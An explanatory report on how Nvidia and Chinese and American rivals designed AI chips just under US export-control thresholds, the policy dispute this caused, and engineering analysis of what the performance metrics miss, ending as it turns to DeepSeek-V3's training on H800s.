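In its quarterly report for the period to April 2023, Nvidia told investors that it had sold "alternative products in China not subject to the license requirements", naming the A800 and H800. It warned that the government could change the rules at any time to cover both chips and the RTX 4090 gaming card, which might leave Nvidia with unsold stock. In October, BIS extended the controls to all three. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to investors filed on the day BIS announced the new rule, names them along with the A100, H100, L40 and L40S.

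The A800 and H800 had always scored above 4,800 in total processing performance, so they came under control as soon as BIS dropped the interconnect condition. The new density threshold mattered for the next group of chips, and BIS didn't need it for these two, though officials told reporters it would catch them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*.

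### Biren, Alibaba, Intel and AMD

Like Nvidia, Chinese chip designers had to adjust to the 2022 limit. They relied on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and BIS's foreign direct product rules covered what TSMC made for them. TechNode (2022), summarising a Financial Times investigation, reported in November 2022 that Alibaba and the Shanghai start-up Biren were redesigning chips to stay under the limit. TSMC had suspended work for Biren because it was unsure whether Biren's chips complied.

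According to Jon Peddie Research, Biren's BR100 originally performed 2,048 TOPS at 8 bits, which is 16,384 on the BIS measure and more than three times the computing limit. The same source gives the chip 512 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to other Biren chips and 128 over a separate CXL connection, for a total of 640. After the rule came out, the specifications on Biren's website added up to 576, according to calculations by the research group Bernstein that Fudzilla reported. The difference of 64 gigabytes per second is what Biren would lose by switching off one of eight equal links between its chips.

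Biren ended up 4 percent below the limit by its own count, but its engineers weren't certain that the count was correct. One of them told the Financial Times that there were "several ways" to calculate the transfer rate. The BR100 consists of two dies, which exchange data at 896 gigabytes per second. If BIS had treated each die as a separate chip, that internal traffic would have put the BR100 over the limit however much Biren cut the external links.

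Another reason for TSMC to hesitate was that a new figure on a website does not prove that a link has been permanently disabled. SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* described the change as evasion and predicted that the government would close the loopholes in the rule. Jon Peddie Research saw a similar weakness in the computing limit, because Biren's figure of 2,048 TOPS was based on a clock speed of 1 gigahertz, which a designer can easily change.

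Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, was considering changes to a new AI processor. Fudzilla reported that the changes might require another test run at the factory. Nvidia, by contrast, could restrict the links on a chip it was already mass-producing.

In October 2023, BIS added Biren to its Entity List, which names companies that need a license for US technology regardless of the specifications. After that, Biren couldn't regain access to TSMC by reducing the speed of the connections between its chips. It has since returned to fast connections, and Converge Digest (2026) reports that in July 2026 Biren presented a system linking up to 1,024 accelerator cards.

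Other Chinese designers still had a reason to stay below the limits. Reuters reported in June 2024 that MetaX and Enflame had submitted less powerful designs to TSMC in late 2023 so that it could manufacture them under the new rule. The companies may simply have been complying, but TSMC would have had trouble confirming it. CSET notes that chip factories lack the technology to screen incoming design files for TPP and performance density.

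Intel designed a Chinese version of its Gaudi 2 AI chip to stay under the link limit of 600 gigabytes per second. The standard Gaudi 2 has 24 Ethernet ports, each carrying 100 gigabits per second in each direction, for a total of 600 gigabytes per second counting both directions. According to press reports, the Chinese version, launched in July 2023, had 21 ports, which carry 525 gigabytes per second. The connection to the host computer adds about 64, bringing the total to about 589. With 22 ports, the total would have been about 614, which is over the limit.

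With its MI250 barred from China, AMD at first relied on the older MI100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* notes that AMD believed this chip was unaffected. The MI100 launched in 2020, two years before the rule, and has a TPP of about 2,950. When AMD later designed a chip for China under the 2023 limits, it asked the Commerce Department for clearance. Officials decided that the chip was still too powerful to sell without a license, Bloomberg reported in March 2024.

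### The H20, L20 and L2

By early December 2023, less than seven weeks after BIS announced the new limits, Nvidia was preparing three more data-center chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, according to Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*. Reuters had reported in November that Nvidia was telling Chinese customers a new chip would be delayed until early 2024. In February, Fortune (2024) reported that Nvidia had begun shipping alternatives that needed no license, and that the government had not licensed it to ship any restricted product to China.

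The H20, the most powerful of the three, uses the same 814 mm² die design as the H100. Its dense 8-bit speed is usually listed as 296 TOPS, or 148 trillion multiply-accumulates per second.

- TPP is 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast, so the score is the same.
- Performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91.

Calculations by Del Sozzo and colleagues support the H20's TPP figure of 2,368. They find that Nvidia's B300, the most powerful chip in their data, has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200 and 23.6 times that of the best chip exportable before the H200, which was the H20. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 and therefore a TPP of 15,832. Multiplying this by 3.54 and dividing by 23.6 gives about 2,375 for the H20, which matches 2,368 within rounding.

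With these two numbers, the H20 avoids all four parts of 3A090. Its density is below the 3.2 threshold that applies at its TPP. It is above the 1.6 threshold, but that one applies only from a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 is 32 points short. Another 4 TOPS would have brought the chip to 2,400 and into 3A090.b.

Nvidia needed at least 740 mm² of silicon to sell a chip with a TPP of 2,368 without a license, because a smaller die would have raised its performance density above 3.2. A 609 mm² die with the same computing speed would have had a density of 3.9. Nvidia therefore used one of the largest dies in the industry for a chip with 15 percent of the H100's computing speed.

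The table gives the figures for Nvidia's China-specific chips. The TPPs are calculated from commonly listed dense speeds, and the die areas are those of the designs Nvidia based the chips on. For the A800 and H800, the last column compares the limit with the chip's total bandwidth, which includes its connection to the host computer (about 64 gigabytes per second for the A800 and 128 for the H800).

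| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Limit it sits under | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,990 | 826 | 6.0 | 1.5 to 2.0 | Interconnect of 600 GB/s (2022) | 23% |
| H800 (SXM) | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3.35 | Interconnect of 600 GB/s (2022) | 12% |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4.0 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | 0.86 | Density of 3.2 | 1.9% |
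| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | 0.3 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090D | About 4,710 | 609 | 7.7 | 1.0 | TPP of 4,800, for chips not meant for data centers | 2% |

Each of the last four chips is just under a different limit. The L20 has a smaller die than the H20, so it reaches the density limit at a lower TPP. A 609 mm² die reaches a density of 3.2 at a TPP of about 1,949, well below 2,400, and the L20's TPP is 98 percent of that. The L2's density is far above 3.2, but that limit doesn't apply because its TPP is under 1,600. Nvidia's L4, an existing product with the same die design as the L2, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, so it would need a full license.

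Nvidia reduced only the specifications that BIS was measuring. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) notes that the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, while the H100 usually has 80. The H20's memory bandwidth is also about a fifth higher, which helps with generating text. Its links run at 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's. When BIS limited link speed in 2022, Nvidia slowed the links and kept the computing speed. After BIS dropped that limit and tightened the ones on computing, Nvidia restored the link speed and cut the computing speed.

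Gupta and colleagues describe the H20 as offering three-quarters of the H100's performance. That figure can't refer to peak computing speed, because the H20's is 15 percent of the H100's. The H20 is better than the H100 in another respect, so a single percentage can't describe how the two chips compare.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company had reconfigured its products so they were not "software hackable in any way", according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. If Nvidia had slowed the H20 with a setting customers could undo, the chip would have scored the same as the H100 and needed a license.

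### The RTX 4090 and the 4090D

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for video games, but the October 2023 rule covered it because its TPP of about 5,285 is 10 percent above the limit for gaming chips. Nvidia therefore had to notify BIS before shipping the card to China.

In late December 2023, Nvidia launched the RTX 4090D in China with 14,592 processor cores instead of 16,384. Removing 11 percent of the cores lowered the TPP to about 4,710, and the card needed neither a license nor a notification. Rumors of a new gaming card for China had circulated earlier that month, according to HotHardware's *US Issues Apparent Warning To NVIDIA Over Redesigned Chip Shipments To China*.

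The 4090D has about twice the H20's computing speed on a smaller die. It avoids a full license requirement only because it is a gaming card. It falls short for data-center work because it has 24 gigabytes of memory, a quarter of the H20's, and lacks the fast links that connect data-center chips.

One of those shortcomings was partly due to software. Gupta and colleagues explain that Nvidia's drivers, the programs that operate the card, prevented 4090s from exchanging data directly with one another. In June 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp. released modified drivers that allowed it. The cards still had no high-speed links, so they did not become equivalent to data-center chips. But a driver restriction is a weak basis for exempting a chip, because outside developers may be able to remove it.

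### What a near miss proves

Chipmakers routinely sell the same die at several performance levels, so a company with enough products will have one slightly below almost any limit a regulator chooses. A score just below a limit therefore suggests but doesn't prove that the chip was designed to meet it. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that manufacturers build spare cores into large chips so that they can switch off defective ones and still sell the die. The full H100 design has 18,432 cores of one standard type, and Nvidia sells versions with 16,896 (92 percent) and 14,592 (79 percent).

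BIS also seems to have set its limits just below the scores of the A100, which Nvidia designed in 2020, so a score close to a limit doesn't by itself show that a chip was designed with that limit in mind.

A chip can also be designed to comply with a limit without coming close to it. Even counting its host connection, the A800 had 23 percent less bandwidth than the 2022 rule allowed. Nvidia could have left another 100 gigabytes per second of links enabled and stayed under the limit. Someone looking only for near misses would have flagged the BR100 and overlooked the A800, even though Nvidia said it had designed the A800 to comply with the rule.

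The pattern across several chips is more informative. Suppose an ordinary product has a one-in-ten chance of falling within 4 percent below a limit that applies to it. The chance that four unrelated products all do so is one in 10,000. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the H20, L20, L2 and 4090D are related, since one company planned them at the same time. But the calculation is meant to detect such a common plan, and coincidence is a poor explanation for four chips that each fall just under a different limit.

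The features a company removed are an even better guide to whether it designed a chip around the export rules. A manufacturer that makes a cheaper version of a chip usually reduces most of its specifications. For the H20, Nvidia cut the H100's computing speed by 85 percent, far more than defective cores could account for, and added memory. It is hard to see a reason for that design other than the export rules. The RTX 4090D is more ambiguous. It has 79 percent of the cores in its full die design, which would be normal for a gaming card, but its timing shows that Nvidia made it in response to the rules. Nvidia launched it for China two months after the RTX 4090 came under control.

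For most of these chips, intent doesn't have to be inferred from the specifications. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test, told investors that the A800 and H800 were alternatives outside the license requirement, and said in late 2023 that it was developing products to comply with the new limits. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H20, L20 and L2 as designed mainly for export. Inferring intent from specifications is useful mostly for companies that say less. AMD's MI100 is easily explained as an ordinary product, since it launched two years before there was a limit to avoid. If the press reports were right, Intel's choice of 21 ports is harder to explain that way, because 21 is the largest number that fits within the limit.

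### Gaming the rule or following it

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made the best-known statement of the officials' complaint on 2 December 2023, when she told a defense forum in California that if a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line that enables them to do AI", she would control it "the very next day" (Martin, 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*).

On this view, the limits are a proxy for a purpose that BIS had explained publicly, and a company that stays within the limits while defeating that purpose is gaming the rule. Fierce Sensors' fuller account shows that Raimondo also faulted the method. "We just draw the line, and they engineer around the line," she said. She wanted officials to explain their intentions to the industry in a continuing discussion, and then to expect companies to comply with those intentions as well as the numerical limits.

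Nvidia replied that it was following the government's "clear guidance" and working to offer compliant products. It had said much the same about the A800 a year earlier. In the companies' view, a published limit defines what they may sell as well as what they may not, so a chip with a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit, is not an abuse. An administration official had described the 2023 version to reporters as "a bright line restriction". CSET, which supports neither side, says that Nvidia developed its earlier China chips "legally".

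Raimondo accepted much of this nine days later. In an interview reported by Cyprus Mail (2023), she said that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China", because most of them would go to commercial uses. She said the government could not allow the sale of the most powerful chips, which would let China train the most advanced models. She also said Huang had told her the week before that Nvidia did not want to break the rules: "Tell us the rules, we'll work with you." Nvidia had a commercial reason to ask, since it held more than 90 percent of China's $7 billion AI chip market.

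The complaint is strongest against the H800. BIS wanted to keep China from training advanced models, and Nvidia supplied a chip with three times the computing speed of the A100, the chip around which BIS had apparently drawn its limits. The H800's slower links were a handicap, since Lee's analyst called the A800's slower links a clear downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips together, and the same would apply to the H800. But BIS concluded within a year that chips like these were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones, and Nvidia was in a better position than anyone to know that in advance.

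The complaint is weaker against the H20. Nvidia gave up most of the computing speed, which BIS had chosen to measure, and Raimondo herself named "highest processing power" as what the government could not allow. Officials may have objected to the chip's memory or its links, but they had left memory out of the limits and had removed links from them two months before Raimondo spoke.

The companies' argument shows that Nvidia broke no rule, but not that the government should leave the rule unchanged. Nvidia had no right to expect the 2022 thresholds to last, and its filings show that it didn't expect them to. The Commerce Department had already said in October that it would update the controls at least once a year.

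If officials controlled a redesigned chip the next day, rather than in an annual update, a company would have to satisfy both the published limit and an official's unpublished view of its purpose. Nvidia had complained about a milder version of this problem in its report for early 2023, saying that investing in advanced chips was riskier if a new product might face new controls by the time it was ready for market. The continuing discussion that Raimondo proposed would reduce that risk because companies could ask officials before building a chip. AMD asked about its chip and learned that it needed a license.

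Such discussions take up officials' time, and BIS had little to spare. Raimondo told the same forum that the bureau had a budget of $200 million, about the cost of "a few fighter jets", and 100 people working on semiconductors.

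## What engineering studies found: what the metrics miss and how fixed limits age

Nvidia's chips for China were slow only by the measures BIS was using when Nvidia designed them. How much that matters to a buyer depends on the workload. TPP is a fair guide to how fast a chip processes a long prompt or does the arithmetic in training, but a chip with a lower TPP can generate text faster than one with a higher TPP.

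### One model on an H20 and an H100

The H100's TPP of 15,832 is 6.7 times the H20's 2,368, but their memory bandwidths are close. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026), a guide to tuning the servers that run language models, lists 4.0 terabytes per second for the H20 and 3.35 for the H100. To serve a single user with the earlier example's model, each chip would have to read 70 gigabytes of weights for every token.

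- H20: 70 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0175 seconds, or at most 57 tokens per second.
- H100: 70 ÷ 3,350 = 0.0209 seconds, or at most 48 tokens per second.

The H20 is 19 percent faster than the H100, although it has 15 percent of the H100's TPP. The arithmetic for one token takes about half a millisecond on the H20 and less than a tenth of a millisecond on the H100. Either chip can do most of this arithmetic while the next weights load from memory, so the H100's extra computing speed saves almost no time.

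The example assumes that the chip handles one request at a time, that the weights fit in its memory (80 gigabytes on the H100, 96 on the H20), and that it reaches its rated bandwidth. Real chips fall short of their ratings. On a cluster of H20s, Liu measured 81 percent of the rated memory bandwidth and 89 percent of the rated 8-bit speed. At that bandwidth, the H20 would need 21.6 milliseconds per token. The H100 would presumably lose something similar, but the H20's 19 percent lead is so small that only a test of both chips could show which is faster. It is safer to conclude that the two are about equal at this task, even though the H100's TPP is nearly seven times the H20's.

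The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and differs only in its memory. The H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the H200 has six faster ones, according to the think tank IFP. At the H200's usual rating of 4.8 terabytes per second, it would read the 70 gigabytes in 14.6 milliseconds and generate text 43 percent faster than the H100.

Other modelling studies find that memory is the bottleneck. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on decode speed, reports that chips serving few requests use 1 percent or less of their capacity for multiplying matrices. Hadidi (2026), in *Should You Split Decode?*, modelled large deployments and estimated that doubling memory bandwidth would cut the time per token by 39 to 49 percent, while doubling computing speed would cut it by at most 1.8 percent. These estimates include hardware that is still being designed, though Hadidi calibrated the model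 against published measurements.

Future chips may vary even more in memory than in computing speed. The four kinds of accelerator that Hadidi compares differ by less than a factor of two in computing speed but by a factor of 163 in memory bandwidth. Some of the bandwidth range comes from packaging, because Hadidi compares products as shipped, and one is a tray of eight chips. Still, a rule based on computing speed would give nearly equal treatment to products that generate text at very different speeds.

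### Many users at once

When a chip serves several users at once, it still reads the weights only once per pass, but each added request requires more arithmetic, which takes about 0.47 milliseconds on the H20 and 0.07 milliseconds on the H100. A pass takes as long as the slower of the two tasks.

| Requests at once | H20, milliseconds per pass | H100, milliseconds per pass | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|
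| 1 | 17.5 | 20.9 | H20, by 1.2 times |
| 37 | 17.5 | 20.9 | H20, by 1.2 times |
| 44 | 20.8 | 20.9 | About equal |
| 100 | 47 | 20.9 | H100, by 2.3 times |
| 300 | 142 | 21.2 | H100, by 6.7 times |

Computing speed becomes the limit at 37 simultaneous requests for the H20 and about 295 for the H100. Liu expresses the same limits as the number of operations a chip can perform for each byte it reads, which is about 74 for the H20 and 590 for the H100. An 8-bit weight is one byte and needs two operations per request, so dividing those figures by two gives 37 and 295. The ratio of the two chips' TPPs correctly predicts the ratio of their speeds only at around 300 simultaneous requests.

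However, a single H100 does not have enough memory for the records of that many conversations. Suppose a conversation is 2,000 tokens long and each token takes up 160 kilobytes, a plausible figure for a model of this size. The H100 has 10 gigabytes to spare, enough for 31 conversations, and the H20 has 26 gigabytes, enough for 81. If we also count the time to read the records, the H100 would generate about 1,300 tokens per second in total and the H20 about 2,100.

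The result reverses if the buyer pools eight chips in a server. The weights then take up a small part of the combined memory, and eight H100s have room for about 1,780 conversations. They would generate roughly 75,000 tokens per second, compared with 17,000 for eight H20s. These estimates exclude the delays from passing data between chips, but those delays probably wouldn't eliminate the H100's lead of more than four to one.

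The H20 also takes longer to process prompts. A 10,000-token prompt requires about 4.7 seconds of arithmetic on an H20, compared with 0.7 on an H100. If the answer is only 100 tokens long, a single user waits about 6.5 seconds in total with the H20 and 2.8 with the H100. People who paste in long documents and want short answers would notice the H20's lower computing speed, but those who ask short questions and want long answers would not.

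Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which helps chips like the H20. For each token, such a model uses only a few of its many groups of weights, called experts, so it does little arithmetic for its size. But chips serving a batch of requests still read most of the weights, because different requests need different experts. Liu calculates that if a model has 256 experts and each token uses eight, a batch of 64 requests uses about 87 percent of the experts. A DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights spread over 16 H20s does about 11 operations per byte read from memory. At 80 percent of its memory bandwidth, an H20 would use 12 percent of its computing speed on that job, and an H100 would use 1.5 percent.

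*LIMINAL* reports an exception for a similar DeepSeek model. With large batches and short conversations, computing speed became the limit on all three DRAM-based designs that the study modelled.

ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that the controls restrict China's ability to train models far more than its ability to run them, and that running them is becoming central to progress in AI. The numbers above support the first claim for small deployments and for mixture-of-experts models at moderate batch sizes. They support it less well for a company that serves thousands of people from pooled servers, where an H100 would be several times more useful than an H20.

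### Searching for the best legal chip

Nvidia made the H20 from a die it had designed for another purpose. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, considered what a company could achieve by designing a chip for the rules from the start. They identified the chip features that the rules limit, then searched the compliant designs and estimated how fast each would run language models. The optimized designs improved prefill by 4 percent and decode by 27 percent compared with a baseline chip that the rules restrict.

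The difference between the two gains is what one would expect from the metrics. With TPP capped, a designer can improve prefill only by keeping the multipliers busy more of the time, but the rules in the study did not cap memory bandwidth, which helps decode.

Ning and Wentzlaff also helped to write *LLMCompass* (2024), a simulator for comparing chip designs on language models. *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (2026), which tests AI agents as chip designers, describes how a search with it works:

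1. The agent proposes a chip, choosing how to divide the silicon between computing circuits, caches and connections to memory.
2. The simulator looks for the fastest way to run each task on that chip. It varies the size of the pieces into which it cuts the matrices, the order of the calculations, and whether the chip loads one piece while working on another.
3. The simulator records the shortest time it found for each task.
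4. It rejects the chip if the design exceeds a fixed area or needs too much of the die's edge, where the connections to memory sit.

The second step keeps the comparison fair, because a good chip would look bad if its work were badly arranged. An engineer searching for legal designs would add the limits on TPP and performance density to the fourth step.

The density limit may even help decode, because it pushes designers toward large dies, which have more edge for memory connections. A square die has about 40 percent more edge than one of half its area.

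A designer can also put the memory on the die. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Groq's LPU, a chip that has no high-bandwidth memory and instead keeps data in hundreds of megabytes of on-die memory. It reads that memory at roughly 80 terabytes per second, 20 times the H20's bandwidth. Because BIS counts caches and other on-die memory toward die area, replacing multipliers with memory both speeds up decode and lowers performance density. But on-die memory holds much less data, and at 500 megabytes per chip, the 70-gigabyte model in the example would need 140 chips.

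Specialized decode chips would make TPP even less informative. Semiconductor Engineering's *Heterogeneous System With Specialized HW For Disaggregated LLM Inference* summarises a proposal from Princeton and the University of Washington to build separate chips for prefill and decode, because existing hardware suits neither phase well. Operators already run the two phases on separate groups of chips, which Hadidi calls standard industry practice. A buyer in China could therefore use permitted chips for decode and save scarcer, more powerful ones for prefill and training.

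### What a simulated gain leaves out

A company might reasonably choose a chip like the H20 over a new design, even though the new design showed a 27 percent improvement in simulation. A new design takes years of engineering, and the company would have to recover the cost from a market that BIS could close at any time. Nvidia could make the H20 from an existing die in a few months and sell it with existing software.

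Speed estimates leave out manufacturing costs. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that larger dies contain more defects on average, so a factory discards more of them unless the design has spare parts. They also warn that a shortage of memory chips is raising prices. Both problems add to the cost of a legal design that gets its advantage from a huge die and a lot of fast memory.

Simulated die areas are also estimates, and errors in them change the calculated performance density. *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* reports that *LLMCompass* estimates the A100's area at 700.7 mm², while Nvidia's published figure is 826 mm². The simulated area would give the A100 a density of 7.1 instead of 6.0. An error of that size could put a design on the wrong side of a limit, since Nvidia's L20 came in under the density limit by less than 2 percent.

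### Limits based on architecture

Ning and Wentzlaff propose an "architecture-first" approach, in which regulators limit the chip features that determine performance on the work they want to restrict. They found that chips with similar theoretical computing speed vary widely in how fast they run a language model. In their simulations, adding architectural limits to the existing measures made the range of performance up to 42.4 times narrower than using theoretical computing speed alone.

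A simplified case shows how specifying memory bandwidth as well as TPP can have such a large effect. Chips with the H20's TPP and memory bandwidths between 1 and 5 terabytes per second would take 14 to 70 milliseconds to read 70 gigabytes, a spread of 56 milliseconds. If the set included only chips with bandwidths between 3.8 and 4.2 terabytes per second, the times would range from 16.7 to 18.4 milliseconds, a spread 32 times narrower.

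If the first set had covered only 3 to 5 terabytes per second, the same condition would have narrowed the spread about fivefold. The factor depends heavily on which designs are in the set, and 42.4 is the largest that Ning and Wentzlaff report. That figure is good evidence that theoretical computing speed alone is a poor predictor, but it doesn't measure how much better a particular new rule would work.

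With a narrower range, BIS would exempt fewer chips that are good at AI despite a low TPP and control fewer that are bad at AI despite a high TPP. Gaming cards are the main example of the latter. Ning and Wentzlaff would replace the data-center marketing test with a test of architectural features, so that a gaming chip would qualify because its design limits its AI performance. An exporter could check this without needing a lawyer to interpret the marketing material.

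Ning's doctoral thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, describes the current rules as seemingly counterintuitive, given how architects usually design chips. For example, architects normally try to get more computing from each square millimetre, but the performance density rule rewards them for getting less.

Adding limits to a rule does not necessarily make it stricter. The 2022 rule covered only chips that reached both of its limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by keeping a chip below one of them. If a chip needs a license when it exceeds any one of several limits, each added limit makes the rule harder to avoid but also covers more ordinary products. Architectural limits may also go out of date faster than a general measure like TPP. A rule written in 2023 around high-bandwidth memory could have missed designs like Groq's, which don't use it.

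### Shorter numbers and a higher TPP

TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so a chip gets the same score at different bit lengths only if halving the bit length doubles its speed. Without this adjustment, progress looks much faster than it is. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe Nvidia's claim that its chips' AI performance rose 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 teraFLOPS in 2016 to 20,000 in 2024. The first figure is for 16-bit numbers and the second is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Under the TPP formula, which excludes the speedup from sparsity, the scores are 304 and 40,000, an increase of about 130-fold.

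The correction works less neatly for Nvidia's B300, released in 2025. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, it performs 4,500 teraFLOPS at 8 bits and 14,000 at 4 bits, which is about 3.1 times as many instead of twice as many. Its scores are therefore:

- at 8 bits, 4,500 × 8 = 36,000
- at 4 bits, 14,000 × 4 = 56,000

BIS uses the highest score, so the B300's TPP is 56,000. Its extra 4-bit speed raises the TPP by 56 percent but doesn't help a developer who trains a model in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The B300 has 3.5 times the TPP of the H100, which has no 4-bit circuits, but 2.3 times its 8-bit speed.

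A designer working under a TPP limit would avoid such lopsided circuits, since a fast 4-bit mode could reach the limit while the other modes were still below it. But a 4-bit mode exactly twice as fast as the 8-bit mode would not raise the chip's TPP. A TPP of 2,400 allows 150 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, 300 at 8 bits or 600 at 4 bits. If developers learn to use 4-bit numbers for work that used to need 16-bit ones, a chip under the same limit could do four times as many useful operations per second.

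Existing chips also benefit from shorter numbers. Storing each of the 70 billion weights in 4 bits would shrink the model to 35 gigabytes, which the H20 could read in under 9 milliseconds. The chip wouldn't need 4-bit circuits, because it would convert the weights to a longer format before multiplying. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that shorter numbers reduce accuracy somewhat and require extra processing, and that they cannot keep getting shorter. The gain is large, but most of it may already have been achieved.

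### A fixed limit and a moving frontier

The gap between the best restricted chips and a legal chip keeps growing, even as better software gets more out of the legal one. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs from the mid-2000s through 2025 and fitted exponential curves to them. They found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that 16-bit speed increased about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold from the A100 to the B200.

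If the best chips double in speed every 1.43 years, a fixed limit becomes stricter relative to them even if BIS never revises it. A limit set at half the speed of the best chip allows a quarter of the best speed after 1.43 years and an eighth after 2.86.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the TPP of Nvidia's B300 with that of the best chip Nvidia could export under different rules. Under the 2022 rule, that chip would have been the H800, and the B300 has 3.54 times its TPP. Under the later thresholds, the best legal chip was the H20, and the ratio was 23.6. The ratio returned to 3.54 when the US government agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H800 because Nvidia based both on the H100's die design.

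The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, which is roughly the product of two factors. When BIS announced the 2023 limits, the H100 had 6.7 times the TPP that the H20 would have, and the B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the H100. The first factor comes from the limits. The second comes from Nvidia's later progress, and it is about half as large but still growing. Hadidi lists Rubin, the next Nvidia generation, at 17,500 teraFLOPS for 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of at least 140,000.

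| Chip | TPP | Compared with the H20 | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Compared with the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 6.7 times | 3.35 | 0.8 times |
| B300 (2025) | 56,000 | 23.6 times | 7.7 | 1.9 times |
| Rubin (announced) | 140,000 | 59 times | 19.2 | 4.8 times |

The differences are much smaller in the memory columns. For a single user generating text, the B300 would be about twice as fast as the H20, even though its TPP is almost 24 times as high. Rubin has nearly nine times the TPP and four times the memory bandwidth of the H200, so an approval based on the H200's specifications will also become more restrictive over time.

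The doubling time is an average over nearly two decades, so it is a poor guide to short periods. It includes one-time jumps, such as the one in 2017 when Nvidia introduced circuits designed to multiply matrices. From the H100 in 2022 to the B300 in 2025, 16-bit speed rose 2.3 times, compared with 4.3 times under the long-run trend. Rubin, which follows the B300, has a listed 8-bit speed almost four times as high. An official who set a limit in 2023 and planned to revise it on schedule would have seen the gap between the limit and new chips grow slowly at first and then very fast.

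Fixed performance density limits tighten in the same way, because newer manufacturing processes fit the same circuits into less space. *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* reports that, in the *LLMCompass* model, moving the A100's design from a 7-nanometre process to a newer one called 4N shrinks it from 700.7 to 515.1 mm². Its TPP does not change, but its performance density rises by 36 percent. A modest chip can therefore become controlled with no increase in computing power.

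As chips improve, more of them reach the fixed limits. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that no Nvidia data-center GPU released before 2019 falls under the 2022 or 2025 rules, while most of those released since 2020 do. At the growth rate they estimate, a product line that starts at a quarter of a limit reaches it in less than three years. Fixed limits may suit an agency that wants the largest possible lead over China, but they also bring ordinary products under a control that BIS designed for exceptional ones.

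The performance gap per chip overstates the disadvantage of a buyer who can afford more chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 provides 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. Prices are the weakest part of their data, because Nvidia rarely publishes them for its best chips and large customers negotiate their own. The buyer also has to power and connect the additional chips, which makes the disadvantage larger than these ratios suggest.

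All these comparisons use peak figures because no single benchmark covers chips released over nearly 20 years. Further work with measured speeds is planned. Ratios between chips are safer than the figures themselves, but reliable only if the chips fall short of their peaks by similar proportions. Every reported gap is also calculated from the B300's 4-bit peak. For a developer working at 8 bits, the gaps would be 2.3 and 15 times instead of 3.54 and 23.6 times.

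The gaps also compare Nvidia's best chip with the best one it may sell to China, but Chinese buyers have other suppliers. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which they consider the best Chinese AI chip. A laboratory that could get the 910C was therefore much less than 23.6 times behind per chip, even when the H20 was the best chip Nvidia could sell to China. But it would have struggled to get enough of them, because Huawei's production capacity in 2025 was about 5 percent of Nvidia's.

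## What the permitted chips were used for, and how many were sold

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model it had trained on H800s, which Nvidia designed to stay within the October 2022 limits. BIS wanted to keep Chinese developers from training advanced models, so V3 is a good test of whether those limits worked. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports benchmark results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time, although V3 trailed both on factual questions in English.

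### DeepSeek-V3 and its 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. The main stage of training covered 14.8 trillion tokens in just under two months and took 2.664 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, training cost $5.576 million. That figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and design experiments, and is much less than it would cost to buy the chips and build a data center for them.

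Some people doubted DeepSeek's training figures, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). A simple calculation suggests the figures are plausible. DeepSeek's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training took about 250 billion operations per token. At the reported 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, each chip processed about 1,540 tokens a second, or 386 trillion operations a second. That is 39 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak, which is normal for a large training run. The calculation doesn't show how many other chips DeepSeek owned.

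### Working around the slower links

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the data for each token had to travel to the chips that held its experts and back. Without further optimization, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing.

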